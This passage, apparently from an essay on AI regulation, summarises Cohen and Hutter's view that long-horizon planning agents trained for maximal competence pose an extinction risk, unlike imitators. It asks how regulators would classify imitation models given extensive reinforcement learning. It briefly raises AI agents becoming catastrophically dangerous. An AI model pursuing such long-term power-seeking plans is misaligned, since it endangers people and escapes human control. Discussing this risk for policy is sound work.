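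Cohen and Hutter likewise distinguish imitators from agents that plan over the long term and that developers train to be as competent as possible. They do consider such agents a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to restrict their spread without burdening imitators. A model that begins as an imitator and then has extensive reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into either category. A regulator would have to ask how much of that training it had, what the rewards measured, and how far ahead it learned to plan.
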